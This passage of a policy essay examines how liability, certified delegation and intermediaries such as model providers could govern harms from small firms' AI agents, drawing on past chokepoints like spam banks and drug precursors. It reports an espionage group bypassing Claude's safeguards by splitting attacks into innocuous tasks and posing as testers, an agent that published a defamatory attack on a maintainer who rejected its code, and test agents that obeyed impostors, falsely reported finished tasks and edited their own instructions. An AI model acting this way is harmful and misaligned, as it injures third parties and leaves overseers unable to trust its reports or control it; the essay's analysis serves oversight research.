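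Certified delegation would give each party a different job. The account holder would authorise the agent and set its limits. The agent provider would have to make it secure, keep auditable records, and restrict how much data it takes and how heavily it uses the platform. The platform would protect its own systems and could shut out agents that fall short, but couldn't reject one simply for being automated. Zhang and Xu think users deserve more freedom in shopping, where agents mainly save time, than on messaging services, where an agent may also read what other people have written.

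Their simulations illustrate the model and don't measure any real dispute. The proposal depends heavily on who certifies. If Amazon wrote the standards, certification might be little better than its current veto. If an independent body charged $10,000 for an audit, the provider in the example would again lose money and wouldn't build the agent, while Meta could easily afford the fee. Certification could then concentrate agents in a few large companies.

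### Over-blocking

The main objection to holding intermediaries liable is that they will turn away too many innocent customers. Suppose a platform earns $50 a year from each of a thousand small businesses, and one of them will do $100,000 of damage this year. If the platform is liable and can't tell which one, its expected cost is $100 per customer, so it does better by refusing them all. If the service is worth $5,000 a year to each business, refusing them all sacrifices $5 million of value to prevent $100,000 of harm.

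The platform could raise its price by $100 instead, and most of these businesses would gladly pay. Over-blocking is therefore worst where the platform can't adjust its prices, for instance because the service is free or it can't charge risky customers more. Small and unusual businesses are still at a disadvantage. If it costs $300 to investigate a customer, a platform will do it for a hotel chain that brings in $10,000 a year, but not for a sole trader who brings in $50.

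One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects an intermediary if it takes certain steps. Under the DSA, a company that hosts other people's content is generally liable only if it knows that something is illegal and fails to act quickly. The company doesn't have to predict which customers will cause trouble, but it has an incentive to remove whatever anyone complains about. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court cited this incentive as a reason to read Section 230 as ruling out liability based on notice. The risk of excessive removal is greater now that an agent can write a thousand plausible complaints about a competitor in an afternoon.

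A safe harbour could instead depend on precautions. A booking platform might be protected if it authenticated its users, stopped them from changing one another's records and kept logs. It could then accept an unfamiliar customer without risking liability for that customer's behaviour. But the list of precautions would need regular updating, and a platform would have little reason to do more than it required.

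The other remedy is to give customers procedural rights. The DSA requires hosting companies to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. Larger platforms must also offer a free internal appeal that isn't decided by automated means alone. Users can then take the dispute to an outside body, although its decision isn't binding. Anysphere, by comparison, offers people it cuts off an email address. American regulators already require large companies to write inspection rights into their contracts and to punish the violations they find. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) warns that a badly designed system of this kind creates "unaccountable authority". Procedural rights for customers would address part of that concern.

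Appeals cost money as well. If reviewing a suspension costs $200, a platform may refuse to admit a customer worth only $50. A right to appeal a suspension doesn't help someone who couldn't open an account. Certified delegation has an advantage here, because an agent that met the published standards would have a right to enter.

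## How regulators have dealt with many small actors before

Certified delegation is still only a proposal, but the problem it addresses is old. Record labels, card networks, drug agencies, road-safety officials and water regulators have all faced many small actors they couldn't pursue one at a time. Most of them looked for a chokepoint, an intermediary that handles so much of the activity that regulating it reaches most of the actors. Whether they found a good one depended largely on the answers to the four gatekeeper questions, about detection, control, evasion and over-blocking.

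### Music file sharing

Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster ran the central index of which users had which songs. The record labels sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that Napster was probably liable, because the company knew about the copying and could block it. Napster couldn't filter out infringing songs well enough to satisfy the trial judge, and it shut the service down that July.

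Napster's users moved to successors such as Kazaa and Grokster, which had no central index to shut down. So in September 2003 record labels started suing the users, with 261 in the first batch and about 35,000 over five years. The labels still depended on intermediaries, because they could see only an IP address and needed a court order to make the internet provider name the subscriber. Most people settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who went to trial, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs, which she said she couldn't pay.

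The lawsuits frightened people for a while. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of that year, though some may only have stopped admitting it. By early 2005 the share had risen to 22%, partly because some people were buying songs legally. If 20 million Americans were sharing files, 35,000 lawsuits over five years meant each had less than a 0.2% chance of being sued in that time.

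Meanwhile the labels kept pursuing companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains the two relevant Supreme Court precedents. In 1984 the Court refused to hold Sony liable for what people taped on its Betamax video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held Grokster liable even though its software also had lawful uses, because the company had encouraged infringement, for example by marketing itself to former Napster users. Grokster closed within months, and file sharers moved on to BitTorrent, which no single company runs.

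Congress had taken a different approach in 1998 for websites that store other people's files. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can notify a site such as YouTube about an infringing file, and the site is safe from liability if it takes the file down and meets some other conditions. This suits a company that can remove a single video. An internet provider has no file to remove, because the songs are on its customers' computers. It can only disconnect the customer, and the DMCA protects it only if it has a reasonable policy of disconnecting repeat infringers.

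Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, rarely disconnected anyone for copyright infringement. According to Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*, the company received 163,148 infringement notices over roughly two years and terminated 32 subscribers. That is about one per 5,100 notices, though many of the notices presumably concerned the same accounts. Sony and other music companies sued in 2018, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of some 10,000 works.

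The Supreme Court threw out the verdict on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended the infringement, which the labels could prove by showing that Cox had encouraged it or tailored its service to it. Knowing that particular customers were infringing wasn't enough. An appeals court had already rejected the labels' other theory, that Cox profited from the piracy, because Cox's customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the breadth of the rule, which she thought left internet providers little reason to keep complying with the DMCA. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) notes that the ruling will probably also affect a similar suit that seeks up to $2.6 billion from Verizon.

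The Court's reasoning was about intent, but Cox would have made a poor gatekeeper anyway. It learned about infringement only from other people's complaints, and its customers could switch to another provider or hide their traffic. The only penalty it could impose was disconnection, which was far too blunt because it would cut off everyone who shared the connection. Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026) reports Cox's argument that the labels' position would threaten "entire households, coffee shops, hospitals, universities" because one unidentified person had allegedly used the connection to infringe. Napster did much better on the first two questions but failed on the third.

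The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when users generate infringing material. The decision doesn't govern negligence, so it wouldn't decide the clinic's claim over its deleted appointment list. A model provider can also refuse one harmful action without cutting off the customer, which weakens the comparison with Cox. Songs copied through Napster kept playing after Napster closed, and a downloaded open-weight model would likewise keep running, but a rented agent stops working when the provider ends the customer's access.

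### Email spam and the banks behind it

Spammers sent email from huge numbers of hijacked computers, and when one batch was blocked, they switched to another. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a chokepoint in how spam made money. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, traced the ones that led to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the payments. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

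The researchers didn't buy from every shop, so this figure depends on the assumption that shops in the same sales network used the same bank. Their purchases supported that assumption, with two small exceptions.

Levchenko and colleagues judged intermediaries by how hard they were to replace as well as by how many shops they served, and found that banks were by far the most promising target. A shop that lost its bank had to wait days or weeks for a new account, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. Domain registration also looked concentrated, since the Russian company NauNet had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for as little as a dollar.

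Visa, Mastercard and the owners of the copied brands soon tried putting pressure on the banks that handled payments for counterfeit shops. A brand owner would order a counterfeit from a shop, learn from the payment record which bank the shop used, and complain to the card network. The network could fine the bank, giving it good reason to close the shop's account. The shop could also lose a lot of money, because banks often held back about 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for months to cover refunds.

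*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 sales networks for two years and recorded what happened when a merchant account went out of use.

| Next purchase from the network | Accounts with no complaint | Medicine accounts after a complaint | Software accounts after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 of 185 (36%) | 3 of 32 (9%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
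| Went through a different bank | 84 of 185 (45%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Never succeeded | 34 of 185 (18%) | 4 of 32 (13%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

Complaints made medicine sellers change banks but didn't increase the number that stopped taking payments. They hurt software sellers much more. The software campaign covered every known network and went after each new account as soon as it opened, so banks had little to gain from taking on these sellers. In late 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the networks selling pirated software had closed. One medicine seller's affiliate complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". The forum messages are important supporting evidence because the numbers in the table are small and brand owners chose whom to complain about.

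Sellers also adapted. Some demanded a scan of the buyer's driving licence to catch undercover purchasers, although one affiliate said only about 10% of orders were then completed. Others sold generic medicines instead of copied brands, which made it harder for a trademark owner to complain. In 2010 close to 90% of medicine sales carried the correct payment code for pharmacies, but by 2012 up to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. A few years later, middlemen were selling "bullet-proof" card processing to counterfeit shops, according to USENIX's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*.

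Even so, the banks were good gatekeepers. They could identify a shop after a test purchase and stop its payments, and shops found it slow and expensive to replace their banks. Because each complaint named a particular merchant, honest businesses rarely lost their accounts.

Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department began in 2013, pressured banks much less precisely. To stop consumer fraud, prosecutors subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment companies to find out which were processing payments for fraudsters. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had meanwhile published examples of merchants it considered high-risk. These included Ponzi schemes as well as sellers of pornography, firearms and drug paraphernalia, according to The Verge Today's *Money sex and power*. Most firearm sales, unlike Ponzi schemes, are legal. But a bank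 that earned a few hundred dollars a year from a gun shop had little reason to keep the account if it might lead to an investigation. When the payments company WePay stopped processing some payments because of a link to pornography, it blamed its own processor for refusing to handle them.

The FDIC withdrew its list of examples in 2014, and the Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation was over. The FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played only a minor part in the operation, but that some of its staff had pressed banks to stop working with payday lenders. It is hard to tell how many lawful businesses lost accounts because of the operation and how many because banks were cautious anyway. Private programmes carry a similar risk. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a case study of payment companies' agreements to cut off counterfeiters, warns that the largest firms have wide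 latitude to decide what is inappropriate and may harm lawful sites.

Tracing payments also works only when the harm involves a payment. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) made this point about spam itself, much of which doesn't directly sell anything. An agent that deletes a clinic's appointment list takes no payment from the clinic. The concierge business pays for its agent by card, but its bank would see an ordinary software subscription. Pressure on banks should therefore do more against people who use agents to run fraudulent shops than against careless owners.

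### Methamphetamine

Almost anyone with a kitchen and some chemicals can make methamphetamine, so the police can't find every laboratory. But most American recipes needed ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Both are also used in cold medicines, and both are made by a complex industrial process that only a few factories run. Controlling these precursor chemicals looked much easier than finding the cooks.

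*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how methamphetamine producers kept switching to products that the law didn't restrict. After Congress regulated bulk powder in 1988, they bought tablets. Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993 and tightened the rules on other products in 1996, but it exempted pills in blister packs, so producers turned to ordinary cold medicines.

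In 1995 the federal government severely disrupted the market by shutting down two suppliers that may have been providing more than half of the precursors used nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in *The War on Drugs*.

| Measure | Change after the 1995 intervention |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% |
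| Admissions for drug treatment | Down 35% |
| Use among people under arrest | Down 55% |

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. Property and violent crime didn't fall substantially even while the drug was scarce. Still, closing two businesses halved hospital admissions, which is a large effect.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states turned to pharmacies, a gatekeeper much closer to the small producers. The states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy, and most also required identification. Because they acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with those that didn't yet. The laws cut the number of laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. The drug's price, adjusted for quality, didn't rise, and workplace and hospital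 drug tests showed no significant fall in use, probably because imports from Mexico replaced the lost supply.

Having fewer laboratories still helped the neighbours, because home laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste. But production moved from many small, clumsy producers to a few large, well-organised ones. Prices rose for a time after Mexico restricted precursors itself, but the Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* reports that they peaked in 2007 and fell during 2008 and 2009, while purity increased. A federal assessment described in Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills* found that Mexican cartels could easily get around their government's import limits. They could also switch to recipes that needed no pseudoephedrine. In the United States, groups of buyers went from pharmacy to pharmacy, each staying under the legal limit.

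The Czech Republic also had many small methamphetamine producers, and something similar may have happened there. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime became more involved after precursor controls, and that arrests and poisonings did not clearly fall.

The 1995 suppliers were good gatekeepers as long as nobody could replace them. Pharmacists are much weaker gatekeepers because they can't tell from the sale of a single box of pills whether the buyer is treating a cold or supplying a laboratory. The rules also inconvenience everyone who wants the pills for a cold.

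Methamphetamine producers have to keep buying precursors because each batch uses them up, but an agent's owner can reuse the software indefinitely and copy it for free. The nearest equivalent to a precursor is the computing power an agent uses each time it acts, which most small firms rent from a few large companies. But a cloud company that sees only how much computing a customer uses has the same problem as a pharmacist selling precursors, because harmful and harmless tasks look much the same.

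### Trucking after 1980

In 1980 Congress made it much easier to start a trucking company, and by 1990 the number of licensed carriers had more than doubled, to over 40,000. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the US Supreme Court put the current number at more than 780,000, using a broader definition of carrier. Many have only one or two trucks.

Deregulation didn't make the roads more dangerous overall. Fatal crashes per mile driven by large trucks have fallen by well over half since 1980, although vehicles in general have also become safer. Trucks were still involved in about 500,000 reported accidents and 5,000 deaths in 2022.

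Carriers can escape a bad safety record by closing and registering again under another name, and officials call those that do so chameleon carriers. In 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people, and investigators found that the operator was a continuation of a company that regulators had ordered off the road weeks earlier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, searched registration records for new applicants that shared details such as an address, phone number or officer with a company that had reason to disappear. It found 759 such applicants for 2005 and 1,136 for 2010. About 18% of them were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Not every match was a real chameleon, but the comparison suggests simple checks of shared details would help regulators decide whom to investigate.

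Federal law also requires carriers to have liability insurance, much as Texas required its oil producers to post bonds. Most interstate carriers of ordinary freight need at least $750,000 of coverage. That minimum dates from the 1980s and would be well over $2 million if it had kept up with inflation. If a carrier with only the minimum coverage and no other assets causes a crash that does $5 million of harm, the victim is left $4.25 million short.

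Some of that money might come from freight brokers, the companies that match sellers' goods with carriers. Roughly 28,000 brokers arrange about a third of American freight. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his parked tractor-trailer in Illinois. He sued the driver, the carrier (Caribe Transport II) and C.H. Robinson, the large broker that had arranged the shipment. Federal regulators had given the carrier a "conditional" safety rating, and Montgomery alleged that they had found problems with its drivers' qualifications, its maintenance and its crash rate. He argued that a careful broker wouldn't have hired it.

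C.H. Robinson replied that a federal deregulation law barred the claim, because it stops states from regulating brokers' prices, routes or services. On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The same law preserves the states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles", and choosing who will drive the truck falls within that authority. The Court didn't decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless, so Montgomery still has to prove it.

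Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who thought the case was close, wrote separately about the consequences. He accepted that brokers often can't tell which carriers are safest, and that consumers will pay for some of the extra vetting, insurance and lawsuits. But federal law did little to make brokers choose safe carriers, and the threat of liability gives them a strong reason not to ignore a bad record. A broker that hires reputable carriers and asks hard questions should usually win if sued. *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, now advises brokers to set a reasonable selection policy and document their checks.

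It is too early to know whether this will prevent crashes. A carrier rejected by one broker can try thousands of others or deal with sellers directly. Chameleon carriers, which re-register as new companies, are a particular problem because they have no bad record to find, and most small carriers have no federal safety rating. A broker could protect itself by refusing every new carrier, but then honest newcomers would lose work too.

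A travel company that outsources its refunds to a two-person agent business is in roughly the broker's position, and a court might ask whether it checked the contractor's record. However, the duty the Supreme Court described covers work with a risk of physical harm, so it wouldn't obviously help a clinic that lost data. Chameleons would also be harder to catch than in trucking. A trucking company that changes its name usually keeps its trucks, which have serial numbers and must pass roadside inspections. The owner of an agent business can copy the same instructions and tools into a new company in an afternoon, leaving an inspector nothing to recognise except perhaps the owner's identity and payment details.

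### Farm runoff

Since 1972 the Clean Water Act has required a permit to discharge pollution into American waters from a "point source", such as a pipe or a ditch. The permit limits what a factory or sewage plant may release and requires it to test its own wastewater and report the results. Regulators can fine those that exceed the limits, and members of the public can sue them.

Rain also washes fertiliser and manure off fields, but most of this runoff needs no permit. It often has no single outlet where anyone could measure it, and Congress exempted agricultural stormwater and water draining from irrigated fields. The United States has about 1.9 million farms. The largest livestock operations, such as dairies with at least 700 cows, count as point sources, but for most other farms the federal government pays for voluntary improvements and leaves any compulsory rules to the states.

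Rivers did get cleaner. The economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro analysed 50 million pollution readings and estimated in 2019 that the share of waters unsafe for fishing fell by about 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. Not all of the improvement was due to the Clean Water Act, because some pollutants were already declining before it passed, but Keiser and Shapiro found clear improvements downstream of sewage plants that had received federal grants.

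Pollution from farms has been much harder to reduce. Nitrogen and phosphorus that flow down the Mississippi feed algae in the Gulf of Mexico, and when the algae decay, they use up the oxygen that fish need. Agriculture supplies most of both nutrients. Federal and state agencies want to shrink the resulting dead zone to below 1,900 square miles by 2035, but its recent five-year average has been more than twice that. Permits for pipes can't meet that target alone. If a river carries 100 tons of nitrogen, 80 from fields and 20 from pipes, halving the pipes' share removes only 10 tons.

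In 2015 the water utility in Des Moines, Iowa, tried to hold an intermediary responsible for pollution from farms. Many Iowa fields drain through underground pipes into ditches run by local drainage districts, and the utility was paying to remove nitrate from the river downstream. It sued three counties' drainage boards, arguing that the districts needed permits and should pay damages. The Iowa Supreme Court held that the districts were immune from damages. The districts were well placed to detect the pollution, but Iowa law gave them no power to stop it, and a federal judge dismissed the case for that reason in 2017.

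Since the 1990s, farms south of Lake Okeechobee in Florida have needed permits from the regional water district, which require them to choose from a list of measures such as applying less fertiliser or holding back water after rain. The farms drain into canals, where the district measures phosphorus for the whole area. Together, the farms must cut phosphorus by 25%, and on average they have cut it by more than half. The district doesn't need to trace phosphorus to individual fields unless the area misses its target.

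Harm from agents can be easier to trace than nitrogen from fields, because an agent's actions can leave a record that identifies the account behind them. But an agent business that dislikes one provider's rules can often switch to another, which is easier than moving a farm to another river. Joint targets like Florida's would be hard to apply to a group whose members can leave so easily.

### Comparing the gatekeepers

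| Gatekeeper | Can it detect the wrong? | Can it stop it? | Can people go around it? | Lawful activity blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Mostly | Yes, by closing the index | Easily | Some | Users moved to other networks |
| Cox | Only from complaints | Only by disconnecting customers | Fairly easily | A lot | The Supreme Court rejected liability |
| Banks serving spam shops | Yes, after a test purchase | Yes | Slowly and at a cost | Little, if complaints name a merchant | Software shops collapsed; medicine shops changed banks |
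| Precursor suppliers, 1995 | Partly | Yes | Within months | Little | Large but temporary fall in drug use |
| Pharmacies, 2004–2006 | Hardly | Only small purchases | Yes, through imports | Little, but many people inconvenienced | Fewer laboratories, same drug use |
| Freight brokers | Partly, from safety records | Only for their own loads | Fairly easily | Some, if they refuse new carriers | Too early to tell |
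| Florida's water district | Yes, for the area as a whole | Yes, through permits | Hardly | Little | Phosphorus fell by more than half |

The third question separates the successes from the failures better than the others do, though five cases can't prove a rule and these differ in much more than their gatekeepers. Napster and the precursor suppliers could stop most of the activity that passed through them, but both lost their importance once people found a replacement. The gains lasted longer where replacing the gatekeeper was slow, as with the banks, or practically impossible, as with the Florida canals. An intermediary's market share is a poor guide to how hard it is to replace, as NauNet's 40% of spam domains showed.

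Gatekeepers can also change who stays in the market. Controls on cold medicine drove out small methamphetamine labs and left the trade to cartels, and pressure on banks created work for specialists in disguising payments. If regulators made it hard for small firms to rent agents, the careful ones might give up, while those intent on harm would pay someone to get around the controls.

In most of these cases, though, people wanted to do what the gatekeeper was there to prevent. Andrew only wanted a gym class. He wouldn't have hired a specialist or switched agents to cancel a stranger's booking, so even a chokepoint that a determined person could easily avoid would probably have stopped him. A chokepoint for agents may therefore prevent many more accidental harms than deliberate ones.

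However, closing a spam shop's bank account or limiting sales of cold medicine gave nothing to people who had already been harmed. Of the five cases, trucking is closest to the clinic's problem. The law requires the small trucking firm to carry insurance, and injured people may also have a claim against the larger company that chose it.

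## What model providers can trace and stop, and what open-weight models change

A business that wants a capable AI agent has far fewer model providers to choose from than a trucking company has freight brokers. In 2026, how few depended heavily on whether one counted money, usage or companies.

### Three ways to count the suppliers

Measured by spending, the supply of models is highly concentrated. Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spent on access to models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to *2026* (2026), an annual report on business AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. These three companies alone produce a score of 4,067, up from 2,770, and American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated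 above 1,800. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has a reason to favor these figures. But the cloud company Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many different models, found a similar pattern. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 61% of spending through the gateway in June.

Measured by usage, the result is almost the reverse. Usage is usually counted in tokens, chunks of text a little shorter than a word. OpenRouter, another gateway, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of them, while the three American models among the top nine processed 19 trillion. One DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion, nearly a third of the total.

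Open-weight models also spread very quickly among Vercel's customers.

| 2026 | Open-weight share of Vercel's tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The June and July figures come from Vercel, with July's published in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports the August figures. By mid-October the share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026).

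Spending and usage differ so much because of price. In June, the average token from an Anthropic model on Vercel's gateway cost at least 14 times as much as one from an open-weight model. A firm might reasonably use a cheap model to sort its email and an expensive one to negotiate with suppliers, and the negotiating probably has more potential for harm.

Gateways also attract developers who like to switch models. Their data leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they overstate how much of the market has moved to open-weight models. Menlo's broader estimate puts open-source models at 19% of business usage. A few heavy users may account for much of the growth, since only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

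In early December, the ten models with the most traffic in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* came from eight developers. But models from different developers may still make the same mistakes. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some developers also train on one another's output. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's output.

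None of these counts covers agents specifically. The best source on agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined 30 widely used agents and found that almost all depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the big American laboratories and the Chinese developers ran their own models. The sample favours well-known products from valuable companies, and it stops at the end of 2025, before most of the growth in the table. Nine of the 30 agents also let customers choose among providers, which makes it easier to leave any one of them.

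It is also unclear how much of this activity is autonomous. Menlo says agents generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. But Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that business token use falls sharply at weekends, as company card spending does, and concludes that people still direct most of this use. Both findings can be true, because an agent that someone starts on Monday morning may use far more tokens than a chat. If so, someone could usually intervene, but they may not be watching.

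### What a provider sees

When a model runs on its provider's computers, the provider knows the email address, payment card and internet address of the account behind every request. Since 2025, OpenAI has also required a government-issued identity document from organisations that want to use some of its more advanced models through the API. The provider can read the instructions an agent receives and the commands it proposes, and usually has software that scans them for signs of misuse. It can then refuse a request, suspend the account or retrain the model.

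Anthropic's own reports show that a model provider can link attacks on many organisations to the same operators, even though each victim could have seen only its own break-in. In August 2025 the company described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand ransoms. That November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The company spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

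In both cases, however, some attacks succeeded before Anthropic stopped them. Providers also choose which cases to publish, so their reports don't show how many they miss.

The espionage group got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. Real security companies send much the same commands. Their contracts with the targets make the work legal, but Anthropic has no way to inspect those contracts.

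Many ordinary business acts are like this. An agent that deletes a clinic's appointment list may be making a serious mistake, or the clinic may have asked for the deletion because it is closing. Whether an advertisement for a weight-loss drug is lawful depends on what the pharmacy puts in the bottle. When Andrew's agent cancelled a booking, the model provider might have seen a command containing a reservation number, but only the gym's system recorded whose reservation it was. A provider can train a model to stop and ask the customer in doubtful cases, but the customer may lie or not know the answer.

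When a request comes through an agent provider, as PocketOS's may have come through Cursor, the model provider may see only the agent provider's account. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models attach a scrambled identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can block one user without cutting off the whole product. But only the business knows who each user is. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting gap in HubSpot's Breeze agents, where the platform can't anticipate every use its customers will make of an agent, and the customers can't inspect the model underneath.

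### One fault in ten thousand firms

Providers have their clearest advantage over everyone else when the same mistake happens in many places. Suppose 10,000 small firms use agents built on one model, each agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and once in every 100,000 actions the model misreads a date and deletes the wrong record.

$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 100 \text{ harms a day}$$

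Each firm sees the fault about once in 100 days. After a month, the provider has 3,000 examples, but roughly 74% of the firms have never had the fault and fewer than 4% have had it twice, so hardly any firm has reason to suspect more than bad luck.

A provider can have the examples without noticing them, because a mistaken deletion looks like a successful one unless someone complains. If one victim in 50 leads to a report, the provider gets two reports a day, mixed in with all its other customer messages, and someone has to recognize that they are related.

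Scanning every action is hard because the fault is so rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the bad deletions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. Each day it would flag 90 real faults and about 10,000 harmless actions, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the provider would need more than 100 full-time reviewers for this one fault. Another model could do most of the reviewing, though it might also fail to recognize the fault.

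Model providers can sometimes detect misuse better by looking for patterns across accounts than by judging actions one at a time. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that summarises conversations and groups similar ones so that staff can study trends without reading individual chats. Clio exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

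Once the provider understands the fault, it can change the model for all 10,000 firms, for example by making it ask for confirmation before any deletion that depends on a date. If that affects one action in 1,000, each firm gets one extra question a day. At 30 seconds a question, answering them takes the firms about 83 hours a day in total, which costs about $3,300 at $40 an hour. If the questions prevent every harm, that is $33 per harm, which would be well worth spending to protect clinics' appointment lists but perhaps not places on a gym waitlist.

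Fixes can go wrong on the same scale. A new safeguard that wrongly refused one action in 10,000 would interrupt 1,000 lawful tasks a day. A retrained model also doesn't reach everyone immediately, because many businesses keep using an older version they have already tested. A provider can put a filter in front of every version more quickly, but filtering is cruder than retraining.

If the firms spread their work over ten providers with unrelated faults, each provider would see its own fault about ten times a day, which is still enough to find a pattern. No single fault would affect more than a tenth of the firms. So several providers may be safer than one, as long as their faults are unrelated.

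### From an agent to a person

Suppose the clinic finds that something has deleted its appointments and wants to know who was responsible. Its own system must have recorded which software sent the command. That record must lead to an account with a model or agent provider, and the account must lead to a real person. Someone must also have kept evidence of what that person told the agent to do.

For most agents, tracing fails at the first step because websites have no stable identifier to check. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents publish one. Six explicitly present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and 21 have no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

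ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests. OpenAI holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce its signature without the secret key. A valid signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who was using it. OpenAI could presumably identify the user from its logs, if it still had them and a court ordered it to look.

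An agent called MJ Rathbun shows what can happen without such a chain. In February 2026 the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free library that scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined the change because the project wants a human to take responsibility for each contribution and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

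Shambaugh wrote about the attack on his own blog, but he couldn't find out whose agent it was. The account had an invented name, and anyone could install OpenClaw without registering. Days later the operator came forward, still anonymously, and called the project a social experiment. According to Shambaugh, the operator denied ordering the post but had given the agent instructions that encouraged strong opinions and discouraged backing down. The operator had also rotated among models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

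Several companies probably held information that could help identify the agent's owner. GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, would have had an email address and IP addresses, and any provider that charged for its model would have had payment details. But to get these records, Shambaugh would have had to spend thousands of dollars suing an unnamed defendant over an insulting blog post and persuading a court to order disclosure. Stopping the agent would have been much easier than finding its owner, since GitHub could suspend an account without knowing who was behind it.

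Even a complete log can contain false entries. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test of OpenClaw agents, which sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners and could be fooled by someone posing as the owner. An entry that reads "owner asked for deletion" might therefore be false. Some agents also reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, and they could edit the files in their own workspaces, including their operating instructions, so a trustworthy log has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

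Signed delegation would help establish who authorised what. Andrew could sign a digital permit that lets his agent make and cancel his own bookings at one gym until the end of the year. The gym's software would check the permit before acting on a command and would refuse to cancel anyone else's booking. If something still went wrong, the permit would show who had granted it. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST began an initiative on agents that lists identity and authorisation among its priorities. For now, though, a gym that required such permits would turn away most of its members' agents.

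In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to delete API logs after 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. If the clinic noticed the missing appointments after six weeks, the best evidence might already be gone.

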